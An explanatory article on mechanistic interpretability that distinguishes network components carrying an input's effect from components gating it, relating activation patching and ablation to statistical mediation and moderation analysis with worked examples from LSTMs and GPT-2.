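# Telling components that carry an input's effect from components that gate it in neural networks

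## Components, interventions and the two roles

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. The network learns these steps from data, and they are hard to understand even for the people who built it. Mechanistic interpretability studies the steps to explain what the whole network does. Much of this work looks for the parts of a network that are responsible for some behaviour, and a part can be responsible in two ways. A carrier transmits the information in the input that changes the output. A gate controls whether, or how strongly, information gets through that the gate does not itself transmit. Statisticians call carriers mediators and gates moderators. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), describes all of mechanistic interpretability as the study of how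 a model's intermediate computations mediate its outputs. On that view, it is important to know when a part is a mediator and when it only looks like one.

### A transformer in outline

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token. Each position in the text has its own residual stream, which starts as this list and runs from the first layer to the last. Each layer reads the streams, computes something and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the residual stream is the sum of the original token's numbers and everything that earlier layers have added. The stream does no computing of its own and serves as the channel between layers.

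A layer usually has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head working at the last word of a sentence can read the stream at an earlier word and add a version of what it finds to the stream at the last word. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. The MLP works on one position at a time. Its units are neurons, and each neuron holds a single number, its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the output of any larger part on a given input. After the last layer, the model converts the final stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it.

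Elhage and colleagues separate two computations within an attention head, one that determines which positions the head draws from and one that determines what it takes from them and writes. Other parts of the model can therefore change which positions a head draws from without supplying any of the content it moves.

A component is any part of the network whose output an experimenter can read and replace. It may be a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a learned feature, which is a pattern across many neurons identified by a separate training procedure. A component only adds to the residual stream, so whatever the stream already contained continues past it. The bypass of a component is every route from input to output that does not run through it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that the residual stream gives every head and neuron a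 bypass by construction, and that a head's bypass includes the other heads in its layer. The whole stream at a given depth has no bypass, because all information has to pass through it. Replacing it at every position with the stream from another input makes the model produce the other input's output. This is true at any depth, so it reveals little about where in the network the computation happens.

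### One sentence, two components

Suppose a model has to continue the text "The parcel is for Mary. On the label the clerk writes the name" with "Mary". Suppose only two components matter, though a real model would use many more. One is a copier, an attention head that reads the name at its earlier position and adds it to the stream at the last position. The other is a switch that turns the copier on after the words "the name" and leaves it off after "the date". The switch contains no information about Mary, and its state would be the same if the parcel were for Paul.

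Disabling either the copier or the switch makes the answer disappear completely, so an experimenter who looks only at this loss cannot tell which component handled the name and which never touched it.

Real models contain pairs of this sort. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads copy a name to the end of the sentence, and others steer the copying away from the name that occurs twice. In the hybrid language models of *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), one block determines which entry of a dictionary the model retrieves, and a separate attention component retrieves it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) calls two groups of features "evidence carriers" and "gates", but the carriers act by suppressing the gates, so the effect passes through both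 groups and the labels alone do not show which role a component plays.

### The contrast and the measure

Before anyone can look for a carrier they have to fix what it is supposed to carry. The usual way is to choose two inputs that differ in one respect, a clean one and a corrupted one. This pair is the contrast. For the parcel, the clean input names Mary, the corrupted input names Paul, and every other word stays the same. A carrier is a component through which the effect of such a contrast travels to the output. A gate is a component whose state changes how much effect another signal has on the output, without transmitting that signal. The quantity to explain is the total effect:

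$$\text{total effect} = \text{output on the clean input} - \text{output on the corrupted input}$$

"Output" has to mean a single number here, and most experimenters use the logit difference, which is the score for the correct answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. In both runs of the example, this is Mary's logit minus Paul's. If the difference is 4 on the clean input and −4 on the corrupted input (the numbers are invented), the total effect is 8.

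Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other measures. A component that raises the logits of all names equally leaves it unchanged. Components also add their outputs to the residual stream, and their contributions to the logit difference roughly add up too, whereas the same change in logits can move a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. They also warn that the difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell. The model favours Paul on the corrupted input, so an intervention that merely breaks the model will lower Paul's logit and look like a partial recovery of Mary. Checking the two logits separately guards against this mistake.

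### A patching run, step by step

Activation patching means running a network on one input while replacing a component's activation with its value from another input. Applied to the copier, the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda set out goes like this:

1. Choose the contrast, here Mary against Paul.
2. Run the model on the clean input. Save the copier's activation and record the logit difference, 4.
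3. Run the model on the corrupted input without interfering, and record −4.
4. Run the corrupted input again. When the computation reaches the copier, discard its output and insert the saved one. Every later layer then computes as usual from the altered stream.
5. Record the logit difference once more. If the name has no other route to the output, it is now 4, and the patch has recovered the entire total effect.
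6. Repeat for every other component of interest.

Patching the switch leaves the logit difference at −4, because "the name" appears in both texts and the saved activation is identical to the one it replaces. For this pair of texts, patching therefore distinguishes two components that looked the same when damaged.

In denoising, the experimenter inserts a clean value into a corrupted run, and the denoising effect is the output gained. In noising, the experimenter inserts a corrupted value into a clean run, and the noising effect is the output lost. Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. They stress that the two are not symmetric. The rest of the network is in its corrupted state during denoising and in its clean state during noising, so a component that depends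 on the rest of the network can have a large effect in one and a small effect in the other. Statisticians have a formal decomposition of this difference.

A successful denoising patch can also hide the contribution of earlier components. The saved activation comes from a run in which they all had their clean values, so it already includes their effects. Those components may therefore matter even if patching the copier alone restores the answer.

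The basic procedure has hardly changed in recent work, though it has variants. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a clean and a corrupted run, saves activations from all layers and records the target token's logit. It also patches groups of positions separately and blends clean and corrupted activations in varying proportions. The terminology varies more. "Interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" can all refer to activation patching, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that some authors also use "activation patching" for ablation.

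### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a fixed or uninformative value, such as zero or an average, and needs no second input. The choice of value can affect the result. Geiger and colleagues compare ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers take the loss of an ability after damage to a brain region as a sign that the region contributes to that ability. In their account, an ablation study is meant to establish whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

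Ablation results are hard to interpret because an ablation can remove several kinds of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The activations reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Ablating a component removes whatever part of this information it held, and losing any of it can make the model answer wrongly. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

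Ablation is more informative when combined with a contrast. With the switch intact, exchanging Mary for Paul changes the logit difference by 8. With the switch ablated, the copier stays off and the same exchange has no effect. Ablating the copier would also reduce the total effect to zero, so this result is consistent with the switch being a gate but does not establish it. The switch qualifies as a gate because the name's effect depends on it, even though patching it across the contrast changes nothing. This pattern appears only when the contrast leaves the gate's state unchanged.

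### Roles are relative to a contrast

The same network can be tested with a different contrast, in which both texts contain Mary but the corrupted one replaces "the name" with "the date". The logit difference is 4 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, where the copier is off. The switch is now in different states in the two runs, and patching its clean state into the corrupted run turns the copier on and restores the answer. The switch therefore carries the effect of the instruction, and it gates the effect of the name. Patching the copier's clean output also restores the answer, because the effect of the instruction passes through the switch and then through the copier.

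Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with prompts about the Colosseum. Using a corrupted prompt in Italian reveals the components that deal with language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" reveals the components that determine which attribute of the landmark the model recalls.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a subtler pair of contrasts. Each prompt lists two entities with an attribute for each, then repeats one entity, and the model must supply its attribute. In one version, the experimenters reverse the order of the two pairs, which changes the right answer's slot in the list but not the answer itself. They can then identify a head that carries the slot, because patching it makes the model produce the wrong attribute. In the other version, they swap the attributes and look for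 heads that carry the attribute itself. The slot version shows that the total effect on the correct answer can be zero even when components inside the model carry different things.

A component can play both roles within a single contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that reads an earlier component's signal and then boosts or cancels it on the way to the output. Its output varies with the signal, so it carries part of the effect, but it also controls how much of the earlier component's contribution reaches the output. Ordinary patching gives the same results here as for a chain in which the earlier component acts only through the later one. Distinguishing the two requires path patching, which patches only the connection between one component and a chosen later one.

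### Why the difference matters in practice

Someone who edits a model wants to change one behaviour and leave the others alone. To make the model write "Maria" wherever it now writes "Mary", they have to alter what the copier transmits, because altering the switch would affect every name. If they want to stop the model from repeating any name, the switch is the better place to edit, because changing how the copier handles "Mary" would still let the model repeat "Paul".

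Monitoring raises a similar problem. A monitor attached to the switch can detect that the model is about to repeat a name but can't identify the name, whereas a monitor attached to the copier can. However, a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts that produced it, so an experiment that contrasts two names doesn't show whether the copier monitor would also identify telephone numbers.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate explanation with a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on the model's internal concept of toxicity, or on something superficial that tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. If it depends on the concept of toxicity, the model is much more likely to behave well on new requests. Suppose that ablating some component stops the refusal. The component may have carried the evidence of toxicity or the mention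 of the group, or it may be a gate that permits refusals of any kind. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher needs requests that differ in toxicity but mention the same groups, and others that mention different groups but are equally harmless.

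## How statistics separated mediators from moderators, 1986–2014

Psychologists and epidemiologists had to tell carriers from gates decades before anyone patched a language model. They studied people, so they couldn't copy an internal state from one subject into another. They usually had measurements of a cause, an outcome and a third variable, and had to work out whether the cause acted through the third variable or only worked in its presence.

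### Moderators and mediators in regression

Baron and Kenny wrote *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (1986) for psychologists who were using the two words interchangeably. They cite a paper on social loafing, the tendency of people to work less hard in a group. The paper states that identifiability (whether anyone can tell who did how much) "moderates" loafing, and in the same paragraph proposes it as a "mediator".

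In Baron and Kenny's account, moderators specify when a predictor affects an outcome, and mediators explain how or why it does. One of their examples of a moderator is the timing of noise. In experiments, noise harmed people's performance on a task only if it came at irregular intervals without warning. The timing changed how much the loudness harmed performance, and the loudness did not affect the timing.

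To test whether a variable Z moderates the effect of X on Y, they add the product of X and Z to a regression:

$$Y = b_0 + b_1X + b_2Z + b_3XZ$$

Raising X by one unit changes Y by b₁ + b₃Z, so the effect of X depends on Z whenever b₃ differs from zero. Only b₃, the coefficient of the product term XZ, counts as evidence of moderation. A large b₂ means that Z itself affects Y, which it can do without changing the effect of X.

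The test for a mediator M uses three regressions: M on X, Y on X, and Y on both X and M. X must affect both M and Y, and M must affect Y when X is held constant. If M is a mediator, adding it to the regression of Y on X shrinks the coefficient of X, to zero if the entire effect passes through M. Any remaining effect suggests other routes, which in a network would be the bypass.

A mediator is caused by the predictor and affects the outcome, whereas a moderator is another cause alongside the predictor. Baron and Kenny prefer moderators that are uncorrelated with the predictor, because the product term is then easier to interpret. The contrast between Mary and Paul met this condition, since swapping the names did not change the switch. *On Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Heterogeneous Causal Graphs* (Watson, Cai and colleagues, 2023) also allows moderators that influence the treatment. A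 network can violate the condition too, when one input feature drives both a gate and a carrier.

Confusing the roles can lead researchers to run the wrong experiment. Some psychologists believed that crowding distresses people because it lowers their sense of control. To test this, they manipulated control, for instance by giving some participants a way to escape, and checked whether crowding distressed those participants less. Baron and Kenny object that even a clear result supports only moderation. To show that control mediates the effect, the experimenters would have had to measure people's sense of control and find that crowding lowered it. The same objection applies to ablation, which gave identical results for the copier and the switch.

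The mediation test also has weaknesses. Errors in measuring the mediator tend to make its effect look too small and the direct effect too large. This matters less for networks because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and manipulate a deep learning model's variables with perfect precision. A more serious problem for networks is that the three regressions contain no product of X and M. Transformers are full of interactions and nonlinear effects, and *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, an introduction for clinical researchers, notes that traditional mediation methods assume no interaction between exposure and mediator and can't accommodate nonlinear effects.

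### Direct and indirect effects

*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) examines the conditions for dividing an exposure's effect on a disease into an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable, and a direct effect, which does not. It shows that the most common method, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give a biased answer.

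Suppose, for example, that smoking and a poor diet both raise cholesterol, and that a poor diet also harms the heart in other ways. Among people with high cholesterol, the non-smokers will more often have a poor diet, since something other than smoking must have raised their cholesterol. Comparing smokers with non-smokers within this group will make smoking look less harmful than it is.

Robins and Greenland show that randomly assigning the exposure does not separate its direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each participant spends one period with the exposure and another without it. They then consider a trial that also randomises an intervention to block the effects of the intermediate. This trial can separate the two effects if the exposure and the intermediate never interact to cause disease. If they do interact, the trial cannot separate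 the effects, but researchers can still use it to estimate how much of the disease due to the exposure could be prevented by controlling the intermediate.

That preventable fraction is useful to a health authority, but it combines disease that the exposure caused through the intermediate with disease that occurred because the exposure harms only people who have the intermediate. The second kind can occur even in people who would have had the intermediate without the exposure.

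*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defined both effects in a way that also works for nonlinear systems. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. To find the drug's direct effect, an investigator has to keep the aspirin dose constant. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect when every patient takes the same aspirin dose, and the natural direct effect is its effect when each patient takes the dose they would have taken without the drug.

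In a linear system, the natural and controlled direct effects are equal, because the drug's direct effect is the same at every dose of aspirin. In a nonlinear system they can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only when combined with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because it is calculated with aspirin at the level the patient would take if untreated, which is none. The controlled direct effect is positive if the investigator fixes the aspirin at an effective dose.

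Indirect effects were harder to define. Keeping the aspirin constant blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct one, but the direct route has no variable that an investigator could keep constant to block it and leave the indirect one. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on it, so any change must come from the aspirin. He argues that such quantities matter for real decisions. If a law forbids employers to ask applicants about their gender, and the employers have no other sign of it, any remaining preference must come from the indirect effect of gender, for example through qualifications.

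Natural effects are difficult to estimate in people because no one can observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same time. Researchers can't know, for example, how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. With a neural network, the experimenter can run the same model on both inputs. The equivalent of giving the untreated patient that amount of aspirin is an ordinary denoising patch.

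### Two quantities under one name

Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one. M(a) is the value that component M takes on the clean input, Y(a) is the output on the clean input, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the output on the corrupted input with M set to its clean value. In this notation Pearl's natural indirect effect is

$$Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

An experimenter can also start from the clean input and take the component's contribution away:

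$$Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

The two quantities can differ. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, the first quantity is 0 for the patient who needs both the drug and aspirin, because aspirin without the drug does not lead to recovery. The second is 1, because withholding aspirin from the treated patient prevents recovery.

Unfortunately both have gone by the name "natural indirect effect". The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls the first one the pure indirect effect, a usage that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues trace back to Robins and Greenland. Many patching papers reserve "natural indirect effect", or NIE, for the second. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, match the names explicitly:

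| Quantity | Pearl | VanderWeele | Patching experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect (PIE) | denoising effect |
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | the same effect with the two inputs exchanged and the sign reversed | total indirect effect | noising effect, often "NIE" |

A reader who meets "natural indirect effect" in a paper should therefore check which input the rest of the network was running on.

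### Four parts of a total effect

In 2014 VanderWeele published a decomposition that covers mediation and interaction together. Besides the two inputs it needs a reference value for the component, m\*, which in a network is the ablated value. The total effect then has four parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{CDE} &= Y(a,m^*) - Y(a',m^*)\\
\text{INT}_{\text{ref}} &= Y(a,M(a')) - Y(a',M(a')) - \text{CDE}\\
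\text{PIE} &= Y(a',M(a)) - Y(a')\\
\text{INT} &= Y(a) - Y(a',M(a)) - Y(a,M(a')) + Y(a')
\end{aligned}
$$

CDE is the controlled direct effect, INT_ref the reference interaction and PIE the pure indirect effect. VanderWeele's name for INT is the mediated interaction. Setting a component to the value it already has changes nothing, so Y(a′, M(a′)) is simply Y(a′). To check that the parts add up to the total effect, combine them in pairs:

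$$
\underbrace{Y(a,M(a')) - Y(a')}_{\text{CDE}+\text{INT}_{\text{ref}}} + \underbrace{Y(a) - Y(a,M(a'))}_{\text{PIE}+\text{INT}} = Y(a) - Y(a')
$$

The controlled direct effect is the input's effect when the component is held at m\*. The pure indirect effect is the effect on the output of changing the component while everything else stays corrupted. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* interprets the interactions as changes in the input's effect. The reference interaction is the change in that effect when the component moves from m\* to its corrupted-run value, and the mediated interaction is the change when it moves from its corrupted-run value to its clean-run value. If a component has the same value in both runs, its mediated interaction is zero, but its reference interaction can still be large.

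If m\* is "no aspirin", the mediated interaction is 1 and the other parts are 0 for the patient who takes aspirin only when treated. The drug has its effect only if it both leads the patient to take aspirin and acts together with the aspirin. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) use three hypothetical examples to argue that this part can be clinically important, though they write that analysts often consider it a nuisance.

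VanderWeele's example is a variant on chromosome 15 that raises the risk of lung cancer. The variant is also associated with smoking, so it might cause cancer by making people smoke more. He used data from 1,836 patients and 1,452 controls, took cigarettes per day as the mediator and set m\* to no cigarettes. People with two copies of the variant had 1.77 times the risk of people with none, an excess of 0.77. Of this, the pure indirect effect accounted for 0.014 and the mediated interaction for 0.034, together about 6 per cent. The reference interaction accounted for 0.42, or 55 per cent, and the controlled direct effect for the remaining 0.30. The estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for the controlled direct effect includes zero, but they suggest that smoking acts mostly as a gate. The variant appears to do more harm to people who smoke, and little of that harm comes from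 changing how much they smoke.

### A gate that stays open

The simplest network with a gate and a carrier computes

$$y = g \times c, \qquad c = x, \qquad g = 1$$

The input x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The carrier c copies x, and the gate g stays at 1 whatever the input is. The output goes from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1.

Patching c moves the whole effect. Inserting its clean value of 1 into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, and inserting its corrupted value of 0 into the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0. Patching g moves none of it, because g has the same value in both runs. But setting either component to 0 removes the effect, because the output is then 0 on both inputs.

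With m\* = 0, the decomposition separates the two components:

| Part of the total effect | Carrier c | Gate g |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 0 | 0 |
| Reference interaction | 0 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | 1 | 0 |
| Mediated interaction | 0 | 0 |

Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when g is at its actual value of 1, but has no effect when g is 0. The difference between these two effects is the gate's reference interaction. It makes up the gate's entire share of the effect, and none of it involves a change in g.

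Baron and Kenny's regressions would not work on recordings from this network. The gate never varies, so they cannot estimate the coefficient of its product with x. The carrier always equals x, so a regression on both cannot divide the effect between them. An experimenter who can set g and c directly avoids both problems.

### What patching and ablation measure

Under the decomposition, a noising patch measures Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), which equals PIE + INT, the portion of the effect that the component mediates. A denoising patch measures PIE alone. Neither includes the reference interaction, so neither can detect a gate that stays the same between a and a′.

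To see what ablation measures, suppose that an experimenter ablates the component under both inputs and records how much of the effect survives. The surviving effect is Y(a, m\*) − Y(a′, m\*), the controlled direct effect. The ablation has therefore removed

$$\text{total effect} - \text{CDE} = \text{INT}_{\text{ref}} + \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

Epidemiologists call this the portion eliminated, and it corresponds to the preventable disease that Robins and Greenland could estimate even with an interaction. Subtracting the portion mediated leaves

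$$\text{portion eliminated} - \text{portion mediated} = \text{INT}_{\text{ref}}$$

In the lung cancer data, the portion eliminated is about 61 per cent of the excess risk and the portion mediated is about 6 per cent. An investigator who saw only the larger figure might conclude that the variant acts mainly by making people smoke. The same mistake is just as easy to make with a neural network, because an ablation that removes an effect is often the most striking result in a study.

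Geiger and colleagues use causal diagrams to represent causal mediation as a chain of three variables and ablation as a collider, in which two variables both act on a third. The chain describes a component that carries the input's effect. In the collider, the ablated component is another cause alongside the input, as a moderator is in Baron and Kenny's account.

Ablating under only one input gives even less information. Suppose a network computes y = c + b, where b is 1 for every input. Here b might be a component that favours the name Mary equally in every text, and it doesn't affect how much the input matters. The output is 2 in the clean run and falls by 1 when b is set to 0, just as the first network's output falls by 1 when its gate is set to 0.

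The corrupted run separates them. Setting b to 0 there lowers the output from 1 to 0, another loss of 1, so the difference between the inputs survives in full. Setting the gate to 0 in the corrupted run changes nothing, since the output was already 0. In general, the difference between the two losses is the portion eliminated:

$$
[Y(a) - Y(a,m^*)] - [Y(a') - Y(a',m^*)] = \text{total effect} - \text{CDE}
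$$

An experimenter who ablates only in the clean run has the first bracket without the second. Three components that do quite different things then give the same result:

| Component | Loss from ablation, clean run only | Portion eliminated, both runs | Portion mediated, noising patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier c in y = g × c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate g in y = g × c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Offset b in y = c + b | 1 | 0 | 0 |

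Adding the corrupted run identifies the offset, and adding the patch distinguishes the carrier from the gate.

### The choice of ablated value

Patching results do not depend on m\*, because neither PIE nor INT contains it, but the reference interaction does. If the experimenter sets the gate to m\* instead of 0, the remaining effect of x is m\*, and the reference interaction is 1 − m\*. At m\* = 0.5, the gate appears responsible for half of the effect. At m\* = 2, the reference interaction is −1, because the ablation opens the gate further and doubles the effect.

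Replacing a gate's value with an average is particularly risky here. If the gate is open on every prompt used to compute the average, the average is 1, so the ablation changes nothing and the gate goes undetected.

Setting a gate's value to zero doesn't always close the gate either, because networks can encode the same gate differently. Another network might store it as h = g − 1 and compute y = (1 + h) × c. This gives the same output for every input, but h is 0 when the gate is open, so setting h to 0 has no effect on an open gate. Closing it requires h = −1.

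If m\* is the component's own value from the corrupted run, the reference interaction is zero by definition, and ablation under both inputs gives the same result as a noising patch. With this choice of m\*, ablation cannot detect a gate whose value is the same under both inputs.

A better value comes from inputs on which the gate is known to be closed. In the parcel example, these are texts that end in "the date" instead of "the name". Inserting the switch's state from such a text reduces the effect of replacing Mary with Paul from 8 to 0, while patching the switch between the Mary and Paul texts changes nothing. The reference interaction is 8, which means that the whole effect of the name depends on the switch being in its "name" state rather than its "date" state.

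Whether a component appears to gate an effect also depends on how the output is measured. Take y = g × c again, but let c go from 1 to 2 while the gate stays at 2. The output rises from 2 to 4. With the gate ablated to 1, it rises from 1 to 2, so the effect has halved and the reference interaction is 1. On a logarithmic scale, the output doubles in both cases and the interaction is zero. Results can differ between probabilities and logits in the same way, so a component that looks like a gate on one measure may be an offset on the other. A gate that closes completely when ablated is an exception, because the outputs on both inputs are then equal and stay equal on any scale.

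### Moderated mediation

In y = g × c, the gate acts on the step from the carrier to the output. Patching the carrier moves the output by 1 when the gate is at 1, by 0.5 when it is at 0.5, and not at all when it is at 0. Baron and Kenny call it moderated mediation when the strength of a mediated effect varies with another variable. To detect it, an experimenter has to patch the carrier at more than one setting of the gate. Patching at a single setting gives a pure indirect effect but doesn't show whether anything else controls its size.

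They distinguish this from mediated moderation, in which an interaction works through a mediator. The switch in the parcel network is an example, since it carries the effect of the instruction and gates the effect of the name. An experimenter can check this by holding the switch in its "name" state while changing the instruction to "the date". If the name's effect stays at 8, the instruction controls that effect only through the switch.

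## Ablation and the first mediation studies of networks, from 2019

Researchers ablated single units of language models before they applied mediation analysis to these models. The early results show what ablation can find and how much other evidence is needed to identify a unit's role.

### Units that remember singular and plural

In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", not "cars". A model that reads from left to right must therefore store the subject's number, singular or plural, until it reaches the verb. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the units that store this number.

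Their model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type that predates the transformer. It reads one word at a time, and each unit keeps a cell value C from one word to the next. At word t the unit computes

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

where C̃ is the new content on offer and h is the activation that the unit sends on. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o are numbers between 0 and 1. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the unit keeps its old content. When f is near 0 and i is near 1, it replaces the old content with the new. An LSTM therefore has gates by design, but its designers do not decide which other units control them. The network learns that in training.

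The model had two layers of 650 units. Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns and counted how often the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then repeated the test with each unit set to zero in turn.

Two units had unusually large effects when set to zero. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent, about chance level. Without unit 988, accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun fell from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Removing either unit made little difference when the verb followed its subject directly or after one or two adverbs. At least ten other units track the number of the most recent noun, which is enough to choose the right verb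 form in such sentences. The two units did matter when the gap was longer, even if it contained no noun. On sentences like "the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy", accuracy fell from 98.7 to 82 per cent for singular subjects without unit 988, and from 99.3 to 79.2 per cent for plural subjects without unit 776.

These losses do not show that the two units store number, because ablating a unit that protected another unit's memory of plural subjects would cause the same loss, also only for plural subjects. The evidence for storage comes from recordings and weights. The cell values of both units depend on the subject's number and hold steady across the intervening noun until the verb. Their connections to the output also affect singular and plural verb forms in opposite ways. One would expect a carrier's state to vary with the input and feed directly into the answer in this way.

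To find what controls the number units' gates, Lakretz and colleagues switched from ablation to a regression that predicts, from the activity of all units, how deeply the current word is nested in the sentence's grammar. They then examined the units with the largest weights. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, rises between the subject and its verb and drops immediately afterwards, even when another noun and verb come in between. Its connections to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming connection, and its connections to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. Unit 1150 therefore pushes both number units to keep what they have stored while it is active. Its connections to the output do not separate singular from plural verbs, so it seems to gate the number information without carrying it.

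Ablating units one at a time had not identified unit 1150, possibly because ablation set the unit to zero. The unit is positive while the number units should keep their stored number and negative when they should update it, so zero lies between the two states and may not make them update. Ablating all the syntax units together lowered accuracy on most of the sentences with an intervening noun, and by more than ablating random groups of the same size, but losing a stored number would have had the same effect. A direct test would put unit 1150 into its "update" state mid-sentence and check whether the subject's number still affects the verb.

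### Mediation analysis of gender bias

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied Pearl's direct and indirect effects to language models. They studied GPT-2's tendency to associate professions with genders. Given "The nurse said that", the small version gives "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent. They measure bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it, which here gives 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1.

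Let a be the prompt with "man", a′ the prompt with "nurse" and Y the ratio. Vig and colleagues express every effect as a proportion of the starting ratio:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(a)/Y(a') - 1\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= Y(a, M(a'))/Y(a') - 1\\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= Y(a', M(a))/Y(a') - 1
\end{aligned}
$$

In the example, the total effect is about 93. The indirect effect follows Pearl's definition, so it is a denoising effect, measured by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and giving one component the value it would have had with "man".

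The experiments on neurons used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, and changed neurons at the position of the profession word. The experiments on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model can continue with "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). The contrasting sentence replaces "she" with "he". Vig and colleagues patched the attention weights, which determine how much a head draws from each position, rather than what the heads write to the residual stream. A head with a large effect therefore passes on the change of pronoun by changing where it draws from.

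Few components had large effects. In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads the selection procedure chose were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle. Changing about 4 per cent of the neurons was likewise enough to match the effect of changing them all, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. A version of the model with random weights had almost no total effect, so the bias comes from training.

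All of these components carry the effect of the contrast that the experimenters chose. Patching misses any gate that has the same state for "nurse" and "man", so the finding that gender bias is concentrated in a few components doesn't show how many gates the bias also relies on.

### Two ways in which effects might add up

Adding up indirect effects is safe only when components do not interact. Vig and colleagues tested two easily confused kinds of additivity.

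One is additivity within a single component, where the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. This requires

$$Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The left side is the noising effect and the right side is the denoising effect, so the condition is that the interaction term (INT) is zero. This need not hold in a nonlinear network. Vig and colleagues computed both sides for every head on every sentence of one dataset and fitted a line with a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The two effects were close on average, though they differed for some heads and sentences. Changing one pronoun probably leaves most of the network in a similar state, which would keep the interaction term small.

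The other is additivity across components. It held roughly for heads, whose separate effects summed to within about 11 per cent of the effect of changing them all together. It failed badly for neurons. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects summed to 4.0, while changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3.

Vig and colleagues interpret this gap as neurons amplifying one another, but some of it may come from measuring effects as ratios. Suppose each of 100 neurons multiplies the ratio by 1.05, regardless of the others. Each has an effect of 0.05 and the effects sum to 5, yet together the neurons multiply the ratio by about 131, an effect of about 130. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add up exactly.

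### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used mediation analysis to study how a model recalls facts, and called their procedure causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its clean value. This is a denoising patch in which the corrupted input is the same prompt with noise added, rather than a different prompt.

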